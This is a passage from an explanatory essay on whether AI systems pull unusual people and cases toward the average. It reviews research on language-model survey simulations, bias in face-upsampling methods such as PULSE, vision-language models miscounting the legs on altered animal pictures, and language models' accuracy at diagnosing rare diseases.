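Both methods predict unusual people about equally badly. For somebody who is really 30 points above the average, the language model's prediction would be about 4 points above it on average, and the regression's between 4 and 5. The regression is more accurate mainly because it adds less irrelevant variation. A better method might extract more from the same records and make predictions for unusual people that are further from the average, so some excess pull is still possible, particularly on questions where the records are informative. But the narrow spread of the twins' answers isn't good evidence of excess pull, and stretching those answers until they vary as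 much as people's would make them less accurate.

The twins were also pulled toward an average that differed significantly from the human average for 105 of the 164 outcomes. They expressed more trust in people than their human counterparts, were more willing to accept hiring by algorithm, and tended to answer factual questions correctly. A person with average views could therefore have a twin whose answers would be unusual for a human.

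### Why fine-tuning widened the spread and lost the person

One possible remedy is *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on specific examples. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' answers from Twin-2K-500 and tested it on the new studies. According to Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. In Twin-2K-500 itself, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced the variance recovered from 5.7 points to 0.5.

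Real answers include many extreme ones, so a model trained on them can learn to give extreme answers more often. If it can't tell who holds the extreme views, it will assign them to the wrong people, as Model B did. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also became worse at predicting the averages, with its error rising from 8.6 to 20.3 points. It became slightly better at predicting people's general tendency to answer high or low, but that tendency accounts for a small part of the differences between people's answers.

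The SocSci210 results suggest one reason the models predicted individuals poorly, though Ahn and colleagues didn't test for the cause. One fine-tuned version of Qwen explained 7.6% of the deviations in the 170 studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% in 40 new studies. GPT-4o-mini, which had trained on none of them, explained 1.5% in the first set and 1.8% in the second. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned how people respond to particular questions, which helped little with other questions.

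### Life satisfaction, norms and neurodivergent adults

Newer models' predictions also vary less than people's real answers. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories from their profiles. Among people at the same income level, real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The models' predictions were 24% (Gemini) to 60% (GPT-5.6 Luna) less spread out.

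Powdthavee's results don't show that Gemini did best or settle which model was closer to the best guess, because his main interest was in groups and not in whether each prediction was correct. GPT's spread would be exactly right for best guesses if the profiles explained 16% of the variance in life satisfaction, while Gemini's would be right only if they explained 57%. The second figure seems high, since life satisfaction depends on so much that surveys don't record.

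His main finding is favourable to the models. Life satisfaction varies more among poor people than among rich people, and all six models broadly reproduced this pattern once he allowed for the narrower overall spread of their predictions. In the lowest of ten income groups, the real spread was 45% above the average for all groups, and Claude's was 58% above its own, much smaller average. The pattern barely changed when he removed income from the profiles, so the models must have inferred it from people's other circumstances. A researcher could learn something from such predictions about where life satisfaction is most unequal, but counting up the individual predictions would greatly underestimate how many people are miserable.

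Language models also make errors about whole countries, which missing personal details can't explain. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares four models' estimates of how acceptable everyday behaviour is with ratings by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey. The estimates also only weakly matched which societies were stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33, so doubling the estimated differences would mostly magnify mistakes. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences that involve vulgarity.

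Within each society, the models' ratings of different situations were more spread out than the survey's, so they weren't simply avoiding the ends of the scale. They can rate the same behaviour as fine at a party and wrong at a funeral, but they apply much the same rules in every society. Prompts in the local language helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the real difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

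Studies of people with unusual psychological traits test more directly what happens far from the average, but there is little evidence from them. Chiappone, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles*, asked 26 Italian adults to complete a written interview and four questionnaires about traits of autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). GPT-4o and a Qwen model then filled in the questionnaires based on the interviews, and overall they did clearly better than chance.

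On two of the questionnaires, the models made larger errors for the 11 people with the most marked traits than for the other 15. On one hyperactivity scale, GPT-4o missed by 0.90 points per question for the high scorers and by 0.29 for the others. But on the other ADHD questionnaire, GPT-4o's errors were almost the same for both groups, and on the second autism questionnaire it did slightly better for the high scorers on several scales. A good guesser would also make larger errors for high scorers. With so few people and two old models, we can conclude little about whether the pull toward the average was excessive.

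### Do models make minority groups more uniform?

A model could still portray some groups as more uniform than others. For *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024), Lee, Montgomery and Lai had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write 52,000 short texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the texts about each group were. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. The difference from White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was only 0.04.

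Two of the stories about African American men, for example, begin "In a world divided by prejudice, he", and both heroes go on to inspire others to rise above it. The model apparently treated the mention of race as the subject of the story. That is a fault in a story generator, but Lee and colleagues compared the texts with each other and not with the lives of real people. Their result shows that the model gave some groups less variety than others, but it doesn't show how far the model pulled any particular person toward the average.

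*Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) summarises related work by Wang and colleagues, who call this loss of variety within a group *flattening*. They distinguish it from *misportrayal*, in which a model speaking as a member of a group reflects what outsiders think of the group more than what its members say about themselves. Both could affect a person who is unusual within a minority, because the model would pull its portrayal of them toward an average that is itself wrong.

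More information about a person should help a model predict what they will say. In Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals personalities with impressive accuracy*, Park explains that interviews capture people's idiosyncrasies, so the models rely less on generalisations about race. Simulations based on interviews were less biased than those based only on demographic facts. Peng and colleagues still found that their simulations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The result for moderates may partly reflect how accuracy was measured, since a guess near the average will be more accurate for people who are near the average.

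In Powdthavee's results, the poorest people remained the most varied group in all six models' predictions, which is evidence against the idea that models always reduce variation the most in disadvantaged groups. However, his models predicted a number from a detailed profile, while GPT-3.5 wrote about people given only a group label.

### The election survey and models trained on behaviour

The US election survey is the clearest exception to the narrow spread. GPT-3's answers there had a spread ratio of 0.99, so narrowing isn't inevitable, though this result covers only four questions, about patriotism, party, ideology and interest in politics. GPT-3 also explained more of people's deviations than the models in the other datasets did, which fits the success with policy questions in Twin-2K-500. But its predictions were still less accurate than the question average, and their correlation with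 people's deviations was 0.33, far below the correlation that best guesses with a spread ratio near 1 would have.

Some developers now train models specifically on human behaviour. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe Centaur, which was trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in psychological experiments. When Peng and colleagues built their twins on Centaur, they performed worse than twins built on GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur started from a weaker model. Dahiya, who works for the simulation company Semilattice, trained a separate model for each of several hundred clusters of similar people. The typical cluster scored 0.775 on accuracy, but predicting the average answer to each question can also score well on this measure, and his questions differed from those in the twin studies.

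*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results so far. Its model, Chiron, was trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments, and then predicted answers that the researchers had withheld. Across 29 areas of behaviour, Chiron got 50% of the answers right, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got between 39% and 42%. Its lead was smaller in four areas absent from its prediction training, where it got 39% and the other models got at most 37%.

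Chiron's estimates of people's personality traits from their Reddit posts also had a spread ratio of 0.57, compared with 0.38 to 0.41 for the three commercial models. This wider spread could have come without any gain in accuracy, as it did for the fine-tuned twins. But Chiron's estimates of psychological traits also correlated better with people's own reports, averaging 0.39 compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models, so they seem to distinguish people somewhat better. Chiron's lead in predicting answers is harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues compared it only with other language models. A program that always picked the most common answer to each question might also have scored well.

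## What happens to unusual faces, bodies and objects in pictures?

A small photograph contains little information about the person in it. If a program enlarges a portrait from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, it has to produce 4,096 pixels for each one it receives. This is infilling, with the missing detail spread over the whole picture. Each original pixel gives little more than the average colour of the block of pixels that replaces it, so a dark one near the eye could be part of a brown iris, a shadow or the rim of a pair of glasses. Many different faces shrink to the same small photograph, and the program chooses among them according to what it has learned about faces.

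The older way to train such programs was to minimise the squared difference between the enlargement and the true photograph. As with test scores, the best guess by that measure is an average. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) show in *PULSE* that the program averages, pixel by pixel, all the realistic pictures that fit the small original, weighted by likelihood. Eyelashes and wrinkles fall in slightly different places in each picture, so averaging blurs them.

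### PULSE and the picture of Barack Obama

Menon and colleagues wanted sharp faces instead. Their program, PULSE, searches among the faces that can be produced by StyleGAN, an image generator trained on portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. PULSE starts with a random face, shrinks it, compares the result with the small photograph and adjusts the face to reduce the difference. After 100 adjustments, which take about five seconds, it usually has a realistic face that matches the small photograph when shrunk. Forty people rated its pictures 3.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.74 for real photographs and 2.92 for the best earlier method. Starting from a different random face produces a different result, which may match equally well.

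PULSE became notorious in 2020, when it turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. A white face can match the low-resolution picture because its pixel values depend on the lighting as well as on the skin.

Menon and colleagues looked into four possible causes. PULSE searches only the region where StyleGAN's typical faces lie, which might exclude people of colour, but changing the region made no difference. The search might also fail to find faces that were there, but more random starts didn't help either. The third possibility was that StyleGAN had no matching face to offer. In a test with 100 photographs per group, PULSE found a match for 79% of Black people, 83% of white people and 87% to 90% of the other groups. White people had the second-lowest rate, so this doesn't explain why faces came out white. (The first public version of PULSE did make matters worse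 by returning a face even when it had found no match.)

The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself, which Menon and colleagues thought the likeliest source of the bias. They quote a count in which 73% of its faces were white and 10% were Black. Their explanation seems right but incomplete. A photograph of a dark-skinned person usually fits dark-skinned faces better than pale ones, so a program that chose among the fitting faces in proportion to their probability should have produced a Black man fairly often, even if only 10% of StyleGAN's faces were Black.

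### The most probable face or a random one?

Suppose 100 people, 80 from a majority group and 20 from a minority, have photographs that become identical when shrunk. A program that has to generate a face for each person can pick the more probable group every time, or it can pick at random, with an 80% chance of the majority and a 20% chance of the minority.

| | Most probable group | Random draw |
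|---|---|---|
| Minority faces in the output | 0 | 20 |
| Minority people given a majority face | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Majority people given a minority face | 0 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Total errors | 20 | 32 |

Always picking the most probable group makes the fewest errors, but they all fall on the minority, which disappears from the output. Random draws keep the minority's share at 20% but make 12 more errors, and they still give only four of the 20 minority people a face from their own group.

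Pixels usually contain some evidence about the group, but it has to be strong to change the outcome. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, give an example with pets, 80% of them dogs and 20% cats. If a blurry picture is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog, then

P(dog | picture) = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

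"Dog" is still the better guess. "Cat" would be better only if the picture were more than four times as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. If no picture is that clear, the most accurate program never draws a cat.

Jalal and colleagues then trained image generators on pictures that were 80% dogs and 20% cats. They shrank photographs of 500 dogs and 125 cats and had two programs restore them. One was PULSE, and the other used *posterior sampling*, which means drawing at random from the pictures that could have produced the shrunken photograph, each chosen in proportion to its probability. A classifier then judged whether each restored picture showed a dog or a cat.

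| Size of the small picture | Method | Cats turned into dogs (of 125) | Dogs turned into cats (of 500) | Total errors | Cats in the output (truth: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | PULSE | 110 | 25 | 135 | 6% |
| 4 × 4 | Random draw | 94 | 110 | 204 | 23% |
| 8 × 8 | PULSE | 101 | 10 | 111 | 5% |
| 8 × 8 | Random draw | 70 | 59 | 129 | 18% |

PULSE's errors look much like those of a program that picks the most probable picture, although it isn't designed to do that. When Jalal and colleagues reversed the proportions so that cats outnumbered dogs, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats at the larger size and only one of 500 cats into a dog, so the cause was rarity rather than anything about cats. Random draws came close to the true shares of cats and dogs, but they made more errors than PULSE. They also made more than the 125 errors that a program would make on the original, mostly-dog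 set by drawing a dog every time.

Even with random draws, 56% of the cats came out as the wrong animal at the larger size, compared with 12% of the dogs. This gap follows from keeping the shares of cats and dogs right. Every cat that becomes a dog must be offset by a dog that becomes a cat, and the same number of errors is a larger fraction of a smaller group. Giving both groups the same error rate would change the shares. With 80 dogs and 20 cats, a 10% error rate turns eight dogs into cats and two cats into dogs, which leaves 26 cats in the output. Jalal and colleagues prove that no method can both keep the shares right and equalize the error rates when one group makes up more than half of the population and can't always be distinguished from the rest by its pixels.

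Whether a program has equal error rates also depends on which groups someone chooses to list. When a program turns an East Asian woman's photograph into one of a South Asian woman, it succeeds if the list treats "Asian" as one group and fails if the list separates the two. A program therefore can't have equal error rates under both lists unless it can tell the two groups apart perfectly. Random draws don't require a list, because they preserve the share of every group among the people whose photographs look the same, including groups nobody thought to name, such as people with a particular scar.

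Preserving the share of people with the scar does little for any one of them, though. If one in a thousand of the faces that fit the photograph has it, one draw in a thousand will show it. Jalal and colleagues point out that dissatisfied users can rerun the program until they get a picture that represents them, but this works only for users who already know what the picture should show. For anyone else, a sharpened face is a poor guide to who was in the photograph, which matters if it is used as evidence.

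### Balanced and skewed training data

Random draws can only preserve the proportions that a model has learned. To test how much the training data matter, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, trained each of five methods on two datasets. FairFace has about 87,000 photographs spread almost evenly over seven racial categories. UnfairFace is a subset of about 20,000 of these photographs that imitates the make-up of a widely used collection of celebrity portraits. More than 80% of the faces in UnfairFace are labelled "White", and only 0.05%, or about ten photographs, are labelled "Southeast Asian".

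Each method then enlarged the same 1,400 photographs (200 per category) from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels. A classifier checked whether the person's race had changed.

| Method | How it produces a face | Race changed after skewed training | Race changed after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | Searches a generator's faces | 65% | 59% |
| pSp | Calculates a single face directly | 56% | 37% |
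| fair-pSp | As pSp, with corrections for race during training | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | Draws at random from the plausible faces | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | Aims for a random draw but takes a faster route | 68% | 36% |

After training on the skewed data, all five methods did comparatively well on white faces and worst on Southeast Asian and Indian faces, the two rarest groups in that data. DDRM's output was the most uneven, with one group, evidently white people, making up about 55% of the faces, although each group supplied only 14% of the photographs.

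The calculation for cats and dogs can be repeated for Southeast Asian faces. White faces are at least 1,600 times as common in the skewed data, so a program that had learned those proportions and picked the most probable group would draw a Southeast Asian face only if the pixels fit one at least 1,600 times better than a white face. This pull toward white faces would be justified by the training data but still wrong for the people who use the program. With balanced training, four of the five methods kept the person's race in 63% to 70% of cases, so the pixels contained a good deal of information that the models had overridden after skewed training.

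The skewed set is also smaller, so every minority has fewer examples as well as a smaller share, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The error rates are also inexact, because the classifier is right only about 71% of the time on FairFace as a whole. Laszkiewicz and colleagues reduced this problem by testing only on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, but it could still misclassify the enlargements.

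The choice of method mattered about as much as the data. Posterior sampling's results hardly changed between the two training sets, while DDRM's went from the worst to nearly the best. Both methods are designed to sample at random, so that design alone doesn't prevent a pull toward the average. Posterior sampling may have done better because it stays closer to the input pixels, though its pictures also tended to be blurry.

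Another test separates the effect of the training data from that of the method more clearly. Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged all the test faces within each of seven racial categories and shrank the results to 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves almost no information about race. Three of the methods then produced 100 faces from each image. When the training data is skewed, a method that sampled perfectly at random should produce white faces a little over 80% of the time, matching their share of that data. They reported about 71% for posterior sampling, 94% for DDRM and 97% for PULSE, so the last two exaggerated the existing majority.

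After balanced training, DDRM and posterior sampling produced faces from each group in nearly equal shares, except that Black faces were still too rare. PULSE produced no white faces, and almost all of its faces were Southeast Asian or Latino. Balancing the data changed which groups PULSE overproduced, but it still overproduced a few. This is good evidence that some methods narrow the output whatever their training data contain.

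Balancing the data by race also leaves other rare features rare. The models trained on skewed data failed to restore bindis (the mark that many Hindu women wear on the forehead) and headscarves, and headscarves stayed blurry even after balanced training. A program that smooths away rare features in a medical scan might remove signs of disease.

### When the picture or the request already gives the answer

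A program that edits a clear photograph doesn't have to guess the way one that enlarges a tiny photograph does. A conventional photo editor blurs a background by changing the background's pixels and copying the rest, so it would have left Naomi Bowman's eyes as they were. A generative editor may instead produce a whole new picture, using the original as a guide. Even the parts that the user didn't ask to change then depend on what the model has learned about faces. If this is what happened to Bowman, a simple remedy is to paste the original pixels back over everything outside the area that the user wanted to edit. This won't work for edits that change a person's pose or the light on their face.

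ChatGPT made Jessica Smith's pictures from a description. Smith writes that it could make her look polished and professional or show her on a sunny holiday, so it evidently followed the common parts of her requests better than the rare one, her missing arm. She later succeeded once, but that doesn't show how reliably OpenAI's newer image model handles such requests.

Smith also wants generators to show disabled people even when the request doesn't mention disability. This is the 80/20 problem with a much smaller minority. A generator that uses the most common body whenever the request doesn't specify one will never draw somebody with one arm. Sampling at random would include such people as often as the training pictures do, which may well be less often than they occur in life.

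When a prompt asks for a disabled person, image generators can drift toward a typical disabled person instead of the average body. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 people with disabilities discussed pictures from image generators. The generators repeatedly produced a reductive stock image for each disability, and users had to experiment with the wording of their prompts to get more variety. The male nurses in Rios-Sialer's stories drifted toward a second stereotype in a similar way.

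Through its *Dear AI* campaign, the prosthesis maker Ottobock offers developers two free collections of photographs of people with limb differences, one for arms and one for legs. These should help if generators draw missing limbs badly because they were trained on few examples.

Lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, though. To make pictures of cars with altered logos for *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now old, for an Audi with five rings. It often drew the usual four. The request stated the number, and a model that can draw four linked rings can presumably draw a fifth, so this looks like excess pull toward the usual design.

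### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Vo and colleagues used altered pictures to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They had Gemini add a leg to pictures of 91 animals (23 birds and 68 mammals) and threw out any picture in which the extra leg wasn't clear. Then they asked five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI how many legs each animal had.

The models answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. They were right about the altered animals only 2% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's normal number of legs. People can count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. The models did somewhat better on other altered objects, such as flags, chessboards and the stripes on Adidas shoes, but averaged only 17% across all seven kinds of picture. GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models Vo and colleagues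 tested, got 5% and 3% of the animals right. GPT-5 had improved much more on chess pieces, where it reached 85%. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

Vo and colleagues tested whether the models fail because they can't detect the extra leg. They used LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model in which one component turns the picture into numbers and a language model then produces the answer. A simple classifier trained on those numbers could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model was right only half the time, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the first component has detected.

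That is probably right, but Gemini had edited only the pictures of five-legged animals, so the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the leg. Also, 95% accuracy isn't enough to justify answering "five" if five-legged mammals are very rare. If one mammal in 100,000 had a fifth leg, a detector that errs 5% of the time would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every real case. A model with that error rate would be right more often if it always answered "four". People can plainly see the fifth leg, so the pull toward four is excessive given the picture, but it may be reasonable given how imperfectly the model reads the picture.

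Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on what was visible raised their average score over all the pictures by two points. Removing the background raised the average from 17% to 38%, presumably because less in the picture suggested a familiar animal or brand. Two labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised GPT-4.1's score on the animal pictures from 10% to 61%. With the same help, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, reached only 8%, and its reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the examples were labelled correctly.

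Training models to point at things worked much better. Molmo, an open model that can mark the position of each object it counts, got 90% of the animals right when it did this, but 49% overall because it often didn't. Moondream, a tiny model that counts by listing positions, got 74%. Both are far smaller than the commercial models, so their advantage didn't come from size. Vo and colleagues also compared larger and smaller versions of models in two open families. In both, the larger version gave the usual answer more often, perhaps because it had memorised more about what is usual.

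Even with pointing, Molmo got only 9% of the altered logos right. Vo and colleagues also tested pictures that no model could have memorised. They drew grids in which the number of circles or strokes per cell rises steadily from the edge to the centre, then changed one cell. Asked about that cell, the five commercial models were right 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that the surrounding pattern would predict. Molmo was right 14% of the time, with or without pointing. Models can therefore pull an unusual case toward the pattern in the rest of the picture, as well as toward what is typical in their training data.

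## Do models miss rare diseases and unusual patients?

A headache can come from a brain tumour, but a doctor who suspected a tumour in every patient with a headache would nearly always be wrong. Doctors therefore have reason to doubt a rare disease, just as a model that reads pictures poorly is usually right to report four legs on a dog that seems to have five. *Bayes' rule* shows how strong the evidence must be to make a rare disease the likely diagnosis.

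Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000. One finding, say an unusual rash, is 90 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, and a second finding, say an abnormal blood test, is 500 times as likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each of these numbers:

odds with both findings = (1 to 9,999) × 90 × 500 = 45,000 to 9,999

The rash alone raises the probability of the disease to only 0.9% (odds of 90 to 9,999). The rash and the abnormal blood test together raise it to 82%. The table shows the same calculation for a million people, assuming that the rash occurs in 90% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it, and the abnormal blood test in 50% and 0.1%, respectively.

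| | Have the disease | Don't have it | Probability of the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| People with the rash | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| People with the rash and the abnormal test | 45 | 10 | 82% |

Multiplying like this works only if the two findings are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it. Two symptoms caused by the same swelling would provide little more evidence than one.

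A model given only the rash should name a more common disease first. If it is also given the test result and still names the common disease, it is pulling the case too far toward the average.

Doctors, however, keep a ranked list of possible diseases rather than a single guess. They use this list, called a *differential diagnosis*, to decide what to test for. A disease with a 0.9% probability shouldn't be at the top, but it may belong further down if it is dangerous and the blood test is cheap. If doctors leave it off the list, they won't order the test that could show whether the patient has it.

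Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 language models, including GPT-5, on 29 standard cases. All the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing alternative diagnoses.

### How often do models find the right rare disease?

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies covering 39,529 cases. The models' first guess was right 43.3% of the time. Language models on their own averaged 35.4%, while systems with extra help, such as medical databases or special training, averaged 52.5%. Most of these figures are for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old.

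The results depended heavily on which collection of cases the researchers used. The table gives language models' scores without extra help. A disease counts as ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one person in a million.

| Collection of cases | Share of diseases that are ultra-rare | First guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 20–24% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 16–20% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 32–46% |
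| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 64.5% |

Rarer diseases seem to be harder for models, but models did about half as well on MAC Medline as on RareBench, even though it has about as many ultra-rare diseases. RareBench often includes many patients with the same disease (one part has 624 cases of 74 diseases), whereas the 301 cases in MAC Medline are all of different diseases. A model that is good at diagnosing a few of RareBench's diseases can therefore get many of its cases right.

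Nguyen and colleagues rated all the results at high risk of bias, usually because the models might have seen the cases during training, which would make the scores too high.

Patients whom doctors have failed to diagnose are a harder test. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on the intake summaries of 90 patients from the network, an American programme for such patients. All 90 had eventually received a diagnosis, typically more than seven years after their first symptoms. Both models missed most of the diseases, but they found more than the network's doctors had found by clinical review. GPT-4o listed the exact disease for 12 patients and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for nine, while the doctors had found it for five.

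Ordinary hospital records are messier than case summaries. For *MIMIC-RD* (2026), Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues started with 1,000 patients from a large American hospital database. A program found possible rare diseases in the notes of 223 of them, and medical students confirmed 145. Five open models then received a list of each patient's symptoms and other features, about 128 per patient, and named the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first 20% of the time and left it out of its ten guesses about 60% of the time. The weakest left it out 77% of the time.

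These low scores don't show a pull toward common diseases. Shyr and colleagues told the models that the patient had an undiagnosed rare disease, and Eiz AlDin and colleagues asked only for rare diseases. A model that failed in *MIMIC-RD* had listed ten wrong rare diseases. It may have favoured better-known rare diseases, but neither study tested for that.

### Missing knowledge, poor ranking or missing information?

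A model can miss a disease because it has learned too little about the disease, weighs the evidence badly, or lacks the evidence it needs. Only the second cause can be excess pull toward the average in the strict sense.

Eiz AlDin and colleagues found that patients typically had at least one feature that Orphanet, a reference database, lists for their disease. They concluded that the models had the relevant information but didn't rank the disease highly enough. However, one matching feature out of 128 is weak evidence, because by their own count a single feature can be associated with more than 1,000 rare diseases. Many of the 128 features presumably also came from whatever else the patient was in hospital for.

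Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, more convincingly separated models' knowledge of diseases from their ability to rank them. They asked six models to list the typical features of 10,892 rare diseases, without mentioning any patient. The lists overlapped little with those of human experts, but they were no worse for the rarest diseases than for more common ones. They then loaded each model's lists into LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the example with the rash, and tested the program on about 8,000 patient records.

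With the lists from Claude 3.7, LIRICAL found the right disease about as often as it did with Orphanet's expert lists, and GPT-4o's lists were nearly as good. But when the same models diagnosed the same patients directly, the share of cases with the right disease in the top ten rarely exceeded 10%. The models evidently had information about these diseases that they didn't use when making a diagnosis. Some of the gap arises because LIRICAL chooses from a fixed list of diseases with standard names, while a model could lose credit for naming a broader category of disease.

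Lack of knowledge still limits some systems. Nguyen and colleagues describe a specially trained model, MINT, that was right 47.6% of the time on diseases in its training set but 7.0% on others. A system that looked up information was right 13.8% of the time on those unfamiliar diseases.

In several comparisons, missing information makes a larger difference than either of the other factors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, trained a model called RareSeek-R1 on rare diseases. Its first guess was right 68.4% of the time when it had patients' full hospital records, but 19.2% of the time when it had only a list of symptoms that a program had extracted from those records. The full records also contain scans, family history, responses to treatment and sometimes genetic findings. A few of these may nearly reveal the diagnosis,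 but a doctor would have them too.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, tested GPT-5 on 8,567 cases at two points in the patient's care. With what a doctor would know at the first visit, its first guess was right 57.1% of the time. Once laboratory results and scans were available, the figure rose to 81.0%. (Doctors may have ordered some of those tests because they already suspected the right disease, so the mere fact that a test was done could be a clue.)

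Many of the low scores in this field therefore come from tests that supply only a list of symptoms, from which even a careful guesser would do badly. The results from LIRICAL are the best evidence of a real fault in how models weigh the information they are given.

### One common disease and one rare disease

A direct test of whether models favor common diagnoses has to include both common and rare diseases and let the model choose either. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) used 28 published cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a very common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. They didn't tell the models which kind of disease to expect. Each model read the patient's history and gave three possible diagnoses, then received the examination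 and test results and gave a final diagnosis.

| Model | COPD: first guess | COPD: final diagnosis | Polychondritis: first guess | Polychondritis: final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

The models' low accuracy on their first guesses for polychondritis is expected. Hardly anyone who walks into a clinic with a cough and a hoarse voice has it, so a good first guess would be something else. Whether the models revised their diagnoses after getting more evidence matters more. DeepSeek and Doubao mostly did, but Kimi and Leftdoctor, given the same results, still got more than 70% of the cases wrong.

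Wang and colleagues read the models' explanations for all 55 wrong final diagnoses of polychondritis and found 61 errors. They attributed nine to what they call frequency-based matching bias, in which a model identifies clues to the rare disease but still diagnoses a common one. Such errors are almost by definition excess pull toward common diseases. Kimi and Leftdoctor made four of them each, Doubao made one and DeepSeek made none.

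Nine out of 61 may be an undercount. The most frequent error, with 21 instances, was ignoring negative evidence, such as a test result that should have ruled a disease out. A model that ignores a negative test for a common disease will leave that disease at the top of its list, which has the same effect on the patient as preferring it for being common. Any such count is also rough, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

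The two diseases differ in more than rarity. COPD mainly affects the lungs, while polychondritis can affect the ears, nose, joints, airways and heart, so its symptoms are harder to connect. A comparison of only two diseases can't separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity. All four models date from early 2025 or before.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO and the hardest published cases

The strongest evidence against a large pull toward common diseases comes from MAI-DxO, a system that combines several simulated doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied an October 2026 paper in *Science*, reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials.

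Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 published cases into a kind of interview. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must ask questions or order tests to learn more. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only if the system asks for it. If a test isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the system was on the wrong track. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

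This design tests whether a system considers a rare disease early enough to look for it, which a complete case summary can't do. MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles. One role keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. That should help with the errors that Wang and colleagues found, since a model told to look for contradictions is less likely to overlook a negative test.

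However, the roles improved accuracy only modestly. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 got 78.6% of the cases right without them, and the older GPT-4o got 49.3%. MAI-DxO with o3 got between 79.9% and 85.5%, depending on how much it could spend on tests. The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the roles did, so the many rare-disease studies that used GPT-4o probably understate what current models can do.

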